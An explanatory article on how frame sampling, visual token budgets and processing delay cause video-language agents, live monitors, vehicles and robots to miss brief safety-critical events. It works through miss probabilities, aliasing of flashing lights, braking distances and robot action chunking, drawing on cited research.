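# How frame sampling and visual token budgets cause AI agents to miss safety-critical events

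## How does an agent turn a camera feed into tokens?

A video-language model takes a text prompt and images from a video, and answers in text. Developers use these models to build agents that search hours of security footage, watch a live camera for trouble, or steer a robot. An ordinary camera records about 30 still images, or frames, every second. Software selects some of these frames for the model, often one or two per second, and converts each one into a limited number of visual tokens, the units in which the model receives image content.

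Skipping frames hardly matters for a lecture or a cooking video, because neighbouring frames look almost alike. But a safety-critical event, meaning one that can lead to injury, damage or an unreported danger if the agent misses it, may last half a second or fill a small corner of the picture. If a warehouse camera records at 30 frames per second (FPS) and a worker steps into the path of a forklift and out again in 0.6 seconds, the recording holds 18 frames of the near-miss. A system that samples one frame per second passes at most one of those 18 to the model. If it passes none, the model's input doesn't show the near-miss at all.

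### From camera to answer

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline that most research models share. Commercial systems appear to follow the same outline, as far as their makers' documents show.

The first step is frame sampling, in which the software picks N of a video's T frames, with N far smaller than T. It usually uses uniform sampling, which takes frames at equal intervals regardless of the video's content or the user's question. The time between two consecutive sampled frames is the sampling interval.

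Next, the software resizes each frame and cuts it into square patches. In Alibaba's current Qwen models, each token represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding*. A full-HD frame (1920 by 1080 pixels) would take about 2,000 tokens at its original size. Shrinking the frame first reduces the number of tokens but loses fine detail.

A visual encoder, a neural network trained on large collections of captioned images, then turns the patches into visual tokens. At this stage, a token is a long list of numbers that describes what its patch looks like.

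Many systems cut the number of tokens again. Pooling replaces neighbouring tokens with their average. Pooling a 14 by 14 grid down to 7 by 7, for example, reduces 196 tokens to 49. Token pruning discards tokens classified by some rule as redundant or unimportant. LLaMA-VID, one of the models that Cao and colleagues survey, uses only two tokens per frame. Systems can also reduce tokens across time. In Alibaba Cloud's sample code for estimating token use, each pair of consecutive frames shares one set of tokens.

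Last, a small network called a projector converts the visual tokens into the numerical space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them and the prompt as one sequence and outputs text, which may be a summary, an alert or a command to a machine.

All the reasoning happens in that last step. A stronger language model, or one that reasons for longer, works from the same N frames as a weaker one unless it can load more. Google's Gemini models recently became able to load further parts of a video while they work, in their "agentic" mode, but the default is still to sample frames once, in advance.

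### The token budget

Systems discard so much because a language model accepts only a limited amount of input at once. Cao and colleagues write the constraint as

N · P + L ≤ B

where N is the number of sampled frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the number of text tokens and B the token budget, the largest number of tokens the system allows for its input. Qwen's *Analyze images and videos* has a worked example for a model that takes 258,048 tokens. With 100 tokens of text and 2,560 tokens per image, (258,048 − 100) / 2,560 gives room for 100 images. At one frame per second, that is a minute and forty seconds of video.

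Video frames therefore usually get far fewer tokens than single images. For the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, Google's *Media resolution* guide lists 70 tokens per video frame by default and 280 at the high setting. Google's general video guide lists slightly lower figures, 66 and 258. An hour of video then needs the following number of visual tokens:

| Sampling rate | 70 tokens per frame | 280 tokens per frame |
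|---|---|---|
| 1 FPS (3,600 frames) | 252,000 | 1,008,000 |
| 2 FPS (7,200 frames) | 504,000 | 2,016,000 |

The soundtrack adds 25 tokens per second, or 90,000 for the hour. Both cells on the left fit comfortably within a budget of one million tokens, the upper right cell just about fills it, and the lower right cell needs twice that budget. This agrees with Google's rule of thumb that a one-million-token model can take about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. Keeping all 30 frames per second at high resolution would use up the million tokens in two minutes of video.

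Frame rate and detail per frame share the same token budget. Going from 70 to 280 tokens per frame quadruples token use, as does going from one frame per second to four. If the tokens are spread evenly over a full-HD frame, each one covers roughly 172 by 172 original pixels at 70 tokens per frame and 86 by 86 at 280. Google considers the lower setting sufficient for most action recognition and description, and reserves the higher one for dense text and small details.

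Token budgets have grown. Cao and colleagues cite a limit of 8,192 tokens for GPT-4, which would hold just under two minutes of video at 1 FPS and 70 tokens per frame. Gemini models now accept a million tokens, and so does Qwen3.6-plus, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models*. At the same rate, a two-minute clip takes up 8,400 tokens, less than one percent of a million, and it would still fit if the system kept all 3,600 of its frames. The hard limit therefore no longer explains why systems sample short clips sparsely. They do so because of cost and delay, since customers pay by the token and longer inputs take longer to process.

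An agent's earlier frames and text also count against its token budget. Anthropic's *Vision* guide notes that in agentic workflows each request resends the full conversation history. A monitor that runs day and night will eventually exceed any fixed budget unless it drops or summarises old frames.

### Fixed rate or fixed number

Two frame-sampling rules are common and easily confused. The first samples at a fixed rate, such as 1 FPS, so longer videos produce more frames. The second takes a fixed number of frames per clip, which keeps the amount of computation constant but widens the interval between frames as the video gets longer. Most of the research models that Cao and colleagues discuss use the second rule, typically with 8, 16 or 32 frames. In a two-minute video, 16 evenly spaced frames are eight seconds apart, so a four-second scene can fall entirely between two of them.

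Alibaba's hosted Qwen models combine the two rules. They sample video at 2 FPS by default, and developers can choose any rate from 0.1 to 10 FPS. If that would produce more frames than a cap allows, the system spaces the maximum number evenly over the whole video, so all videos over the cap get the same number of frames. The last column of this table uses the 2,000-frame cap from Alibaba Cloud's sample code.

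| Length of clip | 1 FPS | 16 frames | 32 frames | 2 FPS, at most 2,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 minutes | 1 s | 8 s | 3.9 s | 0.5 s |
| 1 hour | 1 s | 4 min | 1 min 56 s | 1.8 s |

Depending on the length of the clip, "16 frames" can be denser than 1 FPS or two hundred times sparser. A test result for a 16-frame model therefore means little without that length. An operator can shorten the interval between frames by cutting an hour of video into ten-second clips, but then has to run the model 360 times.

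Frame resolution can also depend on the video's length. VeOmni's *Multimodal Data Processing*, part of the training library's documentation, explains that if every frame kept the same resolution, long videos would produce far more tokens and might exceed the model's limit. Qwen3-VL therefore shares one pixel budget among all the frames. With the constants that Alibaba Cloud gives for Qwen3-VL-Plus, frames sampled at 2 FPS start to shrink once a video is longer than about three and a half minutes, and the number of frames reaches its cap at nearly seventeen minutes. With these settings, a two-minute full-HD clip becomes frames of 1056 by 576 pixels, half a second apart, while an hour from the same camera becomes frames of 480 by 256 pixels, 1.8 seconds apart. Someone who uploads the whole hour gives the model a much coarser view of the forklift than someone who already knows which two minutes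 to upload.

### What current systems do by default

Gemini's static mode, the default for all Gemini models, samples video at 1 frame per second (FPS). Google warns that this rate may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes, and lets developers change it. Alibaba Cloud also advises a higher rate for fast motion. Both companies leave it to whoever builds the agent to choose a suitable rate.

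Developers have even more to decide with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because both companies' vision guides cover still images. To have such a model follow a camera through image input, the developer extracts the frames and so chooses the sampling interval. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request, or one frame every 2.4 seconds for an hour of video. For GPT-6 Astra, it calculates tokens by counting patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplying the count by 1.2. A full-HD frame therefore costs 2,448 tokens at the default setting and 173 at low detail, which shrinks the frame to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. Anthropic allows up to 600 images per request, or one every six seconds over an hour, and applies a tighter limit on image size above 20 images.

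| System | Frames taken by default | Tokens per full-HD frame | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 and 4, static mode | 1 FPS | 70, or 280 at high resolution | about 3 hours, or 1 hour at high resolution |
| Qwen3.7 | 2 FPS, up to a cap | depends on the length of the video | 2 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | the developer decides | 2,448, or 173 at low detail | 1,500 images |
| Claude 4.7 and later | the developer decides | up to 2,691 | 600 images |

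We can't tell from this what sampling rate a particular security product or robot uses. Its builder may have raised the rate, or lowered it to save money, so a buyer would have to ask.

### Three kinds of agent

An agent that reviews recorded video has the whole file, so it can resample a suspicious minute at a higher rate and take its time to answer. The risk is an incomplete record, because if its summary leaves out a near miss with a forklift, probably nobody will watch the video.

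A live monitor receives frames as they arrive, so the software has to choose which ones to send to the model without information about what happens next. If it doesn't send a frame, the model can't use that frame unless something else has stored it. Google's Live API is an interface for continuous conversation with a Gemini model. Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* describes its video input as separate images at only one frame per second (1 FPS), and recommends a size of 768 by 768 pixels. The software captures, compresses and sends each image in turn.

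Robots and vehicles act on what their cameras show, so a missed event can directly affect how they move, with no person checking first. Their cameras usually move too, so objects enter and leave the frame faster than they would with a fixed camera. This category overlaps with live monitors. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists robotics, smart glasses and vehicles together as uses for the same interface, although with glasses the wearer acts.

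### Four points at which an event can be lost

For any of these agents, an event can disappear at four points between the camera and a useful response.

1. Never sampled. The event begins and ends between two sampled frames, and the input holds no trace of it.
2. Lost in token reduction. A sampled frame shows the hazard, but resizing, pooling or pruning blurs or removes it before the language model reads anything.
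3. Present but not used. The tokens carry the evidence, and the answer leaves it out or misreads it all the same.
4. Noticed too late. The agent reports the event correctly, but after the moment when a warning or a brake could have helped.

The first three correspond to the design flaws that Cao and colleagues identify in models that describe recorded clips. Delay does not come up there because nobody has to react to the summary immediately. For live monitors and machines that move, delay can cause a failure even when the earlier steps worked.

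A miss at the first point is easy to establish by comparing the times of the sampled frames with the time of the event. Misses at the second and third points are much harder to tell apart, because in both cases the hazard is visible in the sampled frames but the answer does not mention it. Even when a person can find enough evidence in those frames to answer the question correctly, the reduced tokens that the language model received may no longer contain it.

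Sampling more frames makes a brief event less likely to fall between them, but under a fixed token budget it leaves fewer tokens for each frame, so small details are more likely to be lost. Raising the budget as well eases both problems but gives the model a longer input to process before it can answer, which delays warnings from a live monitor or a robot.

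## How likely is a brief event to fall between sampled frames?

The chance of missing a brief event completely depends on two numbers: the event's duration d and the sampling interval s. Suppose the software takes frames exactly s apart, and the event starts at a random moment that has nothing to do with the sampler's clock. The wait from the start of the event to the next sampled frame is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to s. If the wait is shorter than d, that frame shows the event. If it is longer, the event is already over. Therefore

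P(at least one frame) = min(1, d/s)

The forklift near-miss lasts 0.6 seconds, so sampling at 1 FPS has a 60% chance of capturing one frame of it and a 40% chance of capturing none.

The k-th frame comes (k − 1)s after the first one, and it shows the event only if the event is still going on. The wait therefore has to be shorter than d − (k − 1)s, which gives

P(at least k frames) = d/s − (k − 1), limited to between 0 and 1

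A 0.3-second event has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame sampled at 1 FPS and a 60% chance at 2 FPS. At about 3.3 FPS, the interval between frames is as short as the event, so at least one frame will capture it.

A 1.5-second event sampled at 1 FPS always appears in at least one frame. It appears in two with probability one half, because 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and it never appears in three.

Cao and colleagues hide a four-second harmful clip in a two-minute video. With 16 frames sampled eight seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame lands in the clip is about 4/8, or one half. The ends of the video change this slightly. If the clip lies wholly inside the video, the chance is 48% when the sample includes the video's first and last frames, and 55% when each frame comes from the middle of one of 16 equal segments.

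| Event | Sampling interval | At least 1 frame | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1 s | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 s | 1 s | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 s | 0.5 s | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 s | 1 s | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 s | 8 s | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) call d/s the coverage ratio in *Caved or Convinced*. It is the average number of frames that land in the event. A uniform sampler can miss an event only when this ratio is below 1.

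### Why one frame is often too few

A viewer needs at least two frames to see whether a worker and a forklift are getting closer or moving apart. To tell a collision from a close pass, the viewer usually needs the moment of contact and frames from just before and after it. To tell which of two events came first, the viewer needs a frame from each.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much frame order matters in *Moment-Video*, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about brief events, typically around half a second long. They gave three models the same frames in the correct order and then shuffled. Shuffling left accuracy level or slightly higher on questions about whether something happened. But Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on counting questions, and from 34.7% to 26.3% on questions asking for a description of the action. One well-timed frame may be enough to show that something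 happened, but counting and describing it depend on several frames in order.

Contact is a hard case because it is so brief. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.6 Flash how often a bouncing ball hit the walls in 24-second animations. At about 1 FPS, the model counted correctly in 19.6% of the videos. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when the researchers instead supplied three frames for each contact, taken 0.1 seconds before, at and 0.1 seconds after the moment of contact. That is an upper bound, because they had to know when each contact happened, and the number of frame groups reveals the correct count. A uniform sampler would have to run at 10 FPS to space its frames that closely.

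To test whether models can tell the order of events, Cao and colleagues placed two short action clips in a longer background video and asked nine open models which clip came first. When the models saw 16 frames per video, including one from each clip, five of the nine answered correctly roughly 73 to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then shifted the sampling times so that both clips fell between sampled frames. All nine models dropped to chance because the frames they saw were now identical whichever clip came first.

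The chance of catching two brief events depends on how far apart they start. Suppose each event lasts half a sampling interval, so a uniform sampler has a 50% chance of catching either one. If they start a whole number of intervals apart, the sampler catches both or misses both, so the chance of catching both is 50%. If the gap is half an interval longer, the sampler always catches exactly one. Multiplying the separate chances to get 25% is valid only when the timings of the two events are independent.

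To guarantee k frames of an event lasting d seconds, a system must sample at least once every d/k seconds. If it takes three frames to understand the 0.6-second near-miss, the system needs 5 FPS. The value of k depends on the question and has to be found by testing. The formula also leaves out reaction distance, which can require a moving machine to sample even more often.

### Longer video, same number of frames

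When a system takes a fixed number of frames N from a video of length L, the sampling interval is about L/N and the chance of catching an event of duration d is min(1, dN/L). Once the interval is longer than the event, doubling the length of the video halves the chance. With 32 frames, a 0.6-second near-miss is certain to appear in a ten-second video. The chance is about one in six in a two-minute video and about one in 190 in an hour-long one.

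A cap on the number of frames can leave long gaps between them even when the nominal sampling rate is high. In one test, Liu and colleagues sampled at 8 FPS but allowed many of the models at most 128 frames, so any video longer than 16 seconds would reach the cap. Their longest video lasts 560 seconds, so its frames would be 4.4 seconds apart, and a half-second event would have an 11% chance of appearing in one.

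The cap can also depend on where the model runs. OpenAI's guide allows 1,500 images per request, but Baskar and colleagues hit a limit of 50 when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol through their own deployment. A 24-second video at 4 FPS comes to 96 images, so those requests failed, and the highest rate they could complete was 2 FPS.

### Flashing lights and the sampling theorem

Sampling can also misrepresent an event that repeats. A fast pattern sampled too slowly looks like a slower one or like no pattern at all. This effect is called aliasing, and it is why wagon wheels on film can seem to stand still or turn backwards.

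A system that samples at 1 FPS can mistake a flashing warning light for one that is permanently on or off. Caltrans' *Chapter 4S. Flashing Beacons* (2026), part of California's manual on traffic signs and signals, requires beacons to flash 50 to 60 times a minute and to stay lit for between half and two thirds of each cycle. The US Federal Highway Administration interprets the corresponding federal rule as requiring a constant flash rate. At 60 flashes a minute, one cycle takes one second, so every sampled frame shows the beacon at the same point in its cycle. If the beacon is lit for half the cycle, it is equally likely to look permanently on or permanently off, however long the system watches.

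Small differences in timing produce other false patterns. At 59 flashes a minute, the beacon would seem to stay lit for about half a minute, then dark for about as long. At 50, it would seem to flash once every six seconds, when it really flashes five times.

Cameras can introduce aliasing even before the software selects frames. Many LED lamps switch on and off too fast for people to notice. Imatest (2020), a maker of image-testing software, explains that these pulses can interact with the camera's exposure times and make a lamp appear to flicker. A brake light that looks steady to a driver can then appear to flash like an emergency light.

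The usual reference for how fast to sample is the sampling theorem. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) states that if a signal contains no frequencies above W hertz, samples taken 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely, including its values between samples. A smooth oscillation that repeats once per second therefore needs at least two samples per second, and in practice slightly more.

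A beacon switches on and off abruptly, so its signal contains much higher frequencies than a smooth oscillation would. At 2 FPS, a beacon that flashes once a second and stays lit for two thirds of the cycle can still look permanently on. The dark phase lasts a third of a second and frames are half a second apart, so there is a one-in-three chance that no frame captures it. Sampling at 3 FPS guarantees a dark frame in every cycle.

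The theorem guarantees even less about a single event. Shannon points out that no signal can be strictly limited in both frequency and time. An event with a definite start and end therefore has no highest frequency, so it never quite meets the theorem's condition. He explains the theorem intuitively by saying that a signal without high frequencies can't change much between samples, but a worker stepping in front of a forklift is a large change between samples.

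Engineers often deal with this by filtering out high frequencies before sampling. For video, that would mean blurring neighbouring frames together. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* that visual encoders take separate frames rather than blurred ones. Blurring would also smear a 0.3-second event across the rest of the second.

*EchoPrune* (2026), which proposes a token-pruning method, uses the theorem to argue that sampling only 32 frames from a long video may fall below the rate needed to reconstruct the original, so the model should get more frames. The advice is sound, but d/s is the figure to check for a one-off event, because noticing a near-miss doesn't require reconstructing the whole video.

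### What random sampling changes

A uniform sampler's phase is the point within the sampling interval at which it takes its first frame. The phase doesn't affect the average chance of catching an event that starts at a random time, but it can determine whether the model gets any evidence of the event in a particular video. Zhu and colleagues compared two samplers in actual use that run at the same rate but half an interval apart. Qwen2.5-VL gave different answers to 23.6% of the questions, though its total scores differed by only 0.7 points. Repeating a run changed about 3.7% of its answers. The questions were multiple-choice and about ordinary videos, so 23.6% isn't a miss rate for hazards, but the result shows that many individual answers can depend on the phase even when the average score barely changes.

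A fixed phase is especially problematic when events repeat in step with the sampler. If a machine exposes its blade for 0.4 seconds in every two-second cycle, a 1 FPS sampler that misses the blade in one cycle will miss it in every cycle. Varying the sampling times removes this permanent blind spot and prevents anyone from timing an event to fall in a known gap.

Varying the sampling times doesn't improve the chance of catching one event in one pass. If the software shifts the whole grid of frames by one random amount, the chance is still exactly d/s. If it moves each frame independently to a random point within its own interval, known as jittered sampling, the chance is slightly lower because two neighbouring frames sometimes both land in the same short event. The chance is then r − r³/6, where r = d/s and r is at most 1. Jittered frames can also be almost two intervals apart, so the sampler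 can miss an event longer than s. Choosing all the frames at random across the whole video lowers the chance further, to about 1 − e^(−d/s) for a long video.

| d/s | Even spacing, fixed or random phase | Each frame jittered | All frames random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 48% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 63% |

The event contains an average of d/s frames in every column. Even spacing is least likely to miss the event because it never puts two frames in an event shorter than the interval.

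Random sampling times help when the system can process the same recording more than once, because a second pass with the same times returns the same frames. If each pass uses a fresh random phase, misses are independent, and the chance of catching the event at least once in m passes is 1 − (1 − d/s)^m. For the 0.3-second event at 1 FPS, three passes raise the chance from 30% to 66%. The method in *Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (Wang and Lin, 2025) relies on this effect. It draws several random sets of frames from one video, each with a new chance of including a key frame, and combines the model's predictions.

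Planned shifts do better than random ones. Three passes shifted by a third of a second each amount to sampling at 3 FPS, which catches the same event 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues use this arrangement in PhaseFusion, which runs the model on three staggered sets of eight frames and averages its probabilities for each answer. Averaging suits a multiple-choice test, but in a hazard search, two passes that miss the event could outweigh the one that catches it. An operator might therefore prefer an alert whenever any pass detects something, and accept more false alarms. A live monitor can't make extra passes unless it stores the frames it didn't send.

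### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the time an event starts is independent of when frames are sampled. That assumption fails if, for example, a motion sensor starts the recording, because the first frame then always comes at about the same stage of the event.

The calculation also assumes that d is the time during which a frame would show the event. A forklift may hide the worker for half of the 0.6 seconds, or motion blur may spoil some of the frames. If the event is clearly visible for only 0.3 seconds, the chance of capturing it at 1 FPS drops from 60% to 30%.

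When brief events recur, the number an agent needs to catch depends on its task. Suppose ten near-misses, each lasting 0.6 seconds, happen at one crossing during a shift, at unrelated times. Sampling at 1 FPS will almost certainly catch at least one, which may be enough to flag the crossing as dangerous. But it will miss four on average, and the chance of catching all ten is 0.6%, so a log of near-misses would almost always be incomplete.

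The formula overstates the chance of missing an event that leaves a lasting trace. A pallet may fall in half a second and then lie on the floor for ten minutes, and any frame from those ten minutes shows that it fell. Baskar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash, sampling at 1 FPS, correctly counted changes between lasting states in 37.1% of videos and brief blinks in 6.4%, although the two kinds of animation also looked different. Liu and colleagues had to guard against such traces in their benchmark. They masked the ammunition counter in one video-game clip because its drop from 30 to 27 showed that the character had thrown three weapons, even to a viewer who missed the throws.

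A trace may not show how something happened, such as whether the forklift hit the pallet or the pallet was badly stacked. A near-miss usually leaves no trace, so if no sampled frame falls within those 0.6 seconds, no later frame will show that it happened.

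## How often must a moving car or robot look?

A car has to detect a hazard early enough to brake, whereas software that logs near-misses only has to capture enough frames of each one. The car keeps moving while it waits for the next sampled frame, while the computer processes that frame, and while the brakes engage.

### From delay to distance

Suppose a hazard comes into view just after the camera takes a frame. A full sampling interval s passes before the next frame. The system then needs a processing time p to get from that frame to a decision, and the brakes need an actuation time a to carry it out. The worst-case delay is therefore

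delay = s + p + a

After a hazard appears, a car moving at speed v travels up to v(s + p + a) before it starts to slow down. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres. If the hazard appears at a random moment, the average wait for the next frame is s/2, so the average delay is s/2 shorter than the maximum.

Slow processing also lowers the effective sampling rate. If a computer handles one frame at a time and each takes two seconds, it uses one frame every two seconds, even if the camera supplies one every second. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) write the real interval as the larger of the planned interval and the processing time, p. When processing is the bottleneck, p therefore adds to the delay twice, because the computer must finish an older frame before it can process the first frame that shows the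 hazard. Running several copies of the model in parallel restores the sampling rate, but each answer still takes p.

*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) gives realistic figures for a conventional object detector. Its 30 FPS system for street junctions takes 30 milliseconds (ms) for detection, tracking and the decision, plus 50 to 100 ms for the camera to deliver the frame, so p is 0.13 seconds at the slow end. ReCogDrive, a vision-language driving model, takes about 0.8 seconds on the vehicle, according to *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The table assumes that the brakes respond in 0.2 seconds and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, which adds 13.8 metres of braking.

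| System at 50 km/h | Effective interval | Processing | Worst-case delay | Distance before braking | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector at 30 FPS | 0.03 s | 0.13 s | 0.36 s | 5 m | 19 m |
| Driving model, 0.8 s per answer | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.8 s | 25 m | 39 m |
| Model at 1 FPS, 1 s per answer | 1 s | 1 s | 2.2 s | 31 m | 44 m |
| Model at 1 FPS, 2 s per answer | 2 s | 2 s | 4.2 s | 58 m | 72 m |

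These figures hold only if one frame is enough. If the model needs two frames to detect that a pedestrian is walking towards the road, the third system's delay grows by another second and the car travels 44 metres before braking. Unreliable detection also increases the number of frames needed. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), a paper on small robots that dodge obstacles, calculates the number of looks N from (1 − D)^N ≤ 1 − D_s, where D is the chance of detecting the obstacle in one look and D_s is the chance required for safety. A detector that succeeds 90% of the time needs three looks to reach 99.9%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time needs six. This formula treats misses as independent, which is optimistic if the obstacle is hard to see in every frame.

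The same calculation also gives the minimum frame rate a vehicle needs to stop in time. If the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and its system starts on a new frame as soon as it finishes the last, it has to process about 0.8 frames per second to stop for a stationary obstacle that comes into view 50 metres ahead. It needs about two frames per second if the obstacle appears at 30 metres, and about eight at 20 metres. At 15 metres no frame rate is high enough, because braking and brake response alone take more than 16 metres.

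Delay can also make steering unstable. Weng and Yun tested small driving networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the cars completed about 92 to 100% of their routes. At 200 ms they completed at most 8%, and 83 to 100% of runs involved a collision. The researchers lengthened the control interval along with the delay, so the results reflect both. Each configuration had only 12 runs, and other networks may fail at a different delay.

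### Scoring the answer when it arrives

Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this delay. They compare a detector's answer with the frame it was given, however long the answer took. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) proposed comparing the detector's latest answer at each moment with the actual scene at that moment. They used 30 FPS street video with the true positions of cars, pedestrians and other objects marked in every frame.

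The most accurate detector tested took 700 ms per frame, so each answer was 0.7 seconds old when it arrived and 1.4 seconds old by the time the next one replaced it. When the test accounted for this delay, the detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and locating objects, fell from 38.0 to 6.2. A detector that took only 31 ms scored only 6.0 because it worked on much smaller images and missed most of the smaller objects. The best compromise took 57 ms and scored 12.0.

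One improvement was to let the computer sit idle at times. If the newest frame is already 30 ms old and the next will arrive in 3 ms, waiting delays the answer by 3 ms but makes it describe a scene 33 ms more recent. Predicting where each object would be when the answer arrived helped more. Together with a slower but more accurate detector, these changes brought the score to 17.8. Unlimited parallel processors raised it only to 20.3 in simulation. Prediction only works for objects the detector has already found, so it would miss a pedestrian who stepped out after the last processed frame.

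Later work addressed both speed and prediction. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) used detectors fast enough to finish each frame before the next arrives. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that the accuracy lost to delay depends on the surroundings, and improved accuracy by adjusting the system's settings to those surroundings. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended the test to locating objects in three dimensions. Vision-language models have the same problem as the 700 ms detector, often with longer delays.

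### The lowest safe rate

Processing every frame from every camera can overload a car's computer. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) estimates the lowest frame rate at which a car can still avoid a collision. For each nearby vehicle, the method looks for the longest processing time that still lets the car brake in time. The distance covered while reacting and braking must stay within 90% of the available gap, and the car must end up slower than 90% of the other vehicle's speed. The reaction time includes the time needed to confirm the object over several frames. Each camera's lowest safe frame rate is one divided by the shortest processing time calculated for any vehicle in its view.

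The researchers checked the method in nine simulated traffic scenes by running NVIDIA's driving software at rates from 1 to 30 FPS. In five scenes, the car avoided a collision even at 1 FPS. In one of these, it was following another car at 113 km/h, 50 metres behind, when that car braked to a stop. The most demanding scene needed 6 FPS. At 64 km/h, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle, while cars on both sides left no room to swerve. The method's estimates were never below the lowest rate that avoided a collision in the simulations. Three cameras together never needed more than 36% of the frames they would produce at 30 FPS each.

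A vision-language model sampling at 6 FPS may still be unsafe in the hardest scene. Hsiao and colleagues derive the rate from the tolerable processing time, so 6 FPS means an answer within 167 ms. A model that receives six frames per second but answers a second later is too slow. The method also leaves out hidden and not-yet-detected objects. A side camera with nothing dangerous in view gets a low rate, even though someone may be about to step out from behind a parked van. To cover that case, a designer has to set a minimum rate based on the shortest distance at which a person could appear.

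### Driving with a slow model

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course in an empty car park. The car kept carrying out its current command while the model worked on the next. The median time from a model's previous tool call to its next driving command was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. At 50 km/h, a car covers 68 metres in 4.9 seconds. The test car stayed below 3 metres per second, but it still typically moved about four metres between the last frame Astra saw and the start of its next command. The steering also took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change while the car was rolling, and 4.0 seconds from a standstill.

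Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. On that attempt, it requested speeds of 0.5–0.8 metres per second, down from 0.7–1.5, and checked the camera 33 times instead of 13. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where models misjudged which side of the cones to drive on, so faster answers alone would not have prevented most failures. Each model had only one independent trial.

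A common remedy is to divide the work between a slow model and a fast one. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a large model update its understanding of the scene five times a second in CARLA, while a small network looked at the current frame and steered 20 times a second. Raising the small network's rate from 10 to 20 times a second increased average route completion from 82.1% to 94.0% and cut red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. But the full system hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the older system it was meant to improve on. The researchers attribute this to the small network reaching traffic it had not learned to handle.

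A fast controller can also work without fresh frames. In simulations in *Beyond Planning* (2026), performance collapsed when perception results arrived five times a second and the car held each command until the next result, but it stayed almost level when a fast controller corrected the car's motion between results. Such a controller can keep the car on its planned path, but it can't brake for something that hasn't appeared in a processed frame.

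No published official accident investigation appears to name a camera's sampling or refresh rate as a cause.

### Robots that act in chunks

Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. To make the motion smooth, the model usually plans a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, from one set of images. The camera may keep recording during the chunk, but the model doesn't use new frames until it plans again. The length of the chunk therefore acts much like a sampling interval when an obstacle appears suddenly.

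*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that plans one second of motion in 50 steps. In the standard arrangement, the robot carries out the first half-second of a plan, then pauses for about 0.09 seconds while the model computes the next one. If an obstacle appears just after the robot looks, the model finishes computing a plan that doesn't account for it, and the robot carries out the first half-second of that plan before the model computes a new one. The robot therefore takes almost 0.7 seconds to respond, or about 1.1 seconds if computing or network delays add 0.2 seconds each time it plans.

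Their method, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. It keeps the movements the robot will make during the computation and uses the newest frame to plan the rest so that they follow smoothly. The researchers tested it on six tasks, such as folding shirts and lighting a candle, with 10 trials per task and method. Adding 100 or 200 ms of delay didn't slow the robot's work, whereas the robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew. Two versions of another method, which averages overlapping chunks, shook the robot so much that they triggered its protective stop.

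Shirts and candles don't move by themselves, however. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) notes that most standard robot tests also keep objects still. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated test in which objects move at up to one metre per second and may change direction or be pushed while the robot is computing or acting. Nine existing methods succeeded in 0.4 to 13.6% of trials. π0.5 succeeded in 11.2% with real-time chunking and 11.1% without it. The earlier tests had mainly measured smooth motion under delay, which is a different ability from responding quickly to change.

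Xie and colleagues' model succeeded in 47.1% of trials. It is small, computes while the robot moves, and discards planned movements whose time has already passed. Without discarding them, success fell to 39.7%. Replacing the model's image encoder with a slower one cut success to 28.9%, although the two encoders may also differ in how well they capture what is in the image. The slower encoder raised computing time from 0.23 to 0.52 seconds per chunk of planned movements. In those times, an object moving at one metre per second travels 23 and 52 centimetres. The full model succeeded in only 38.5% of trials with abrupt changes of motion and 26.5% of those with pushes and similar disturbances.

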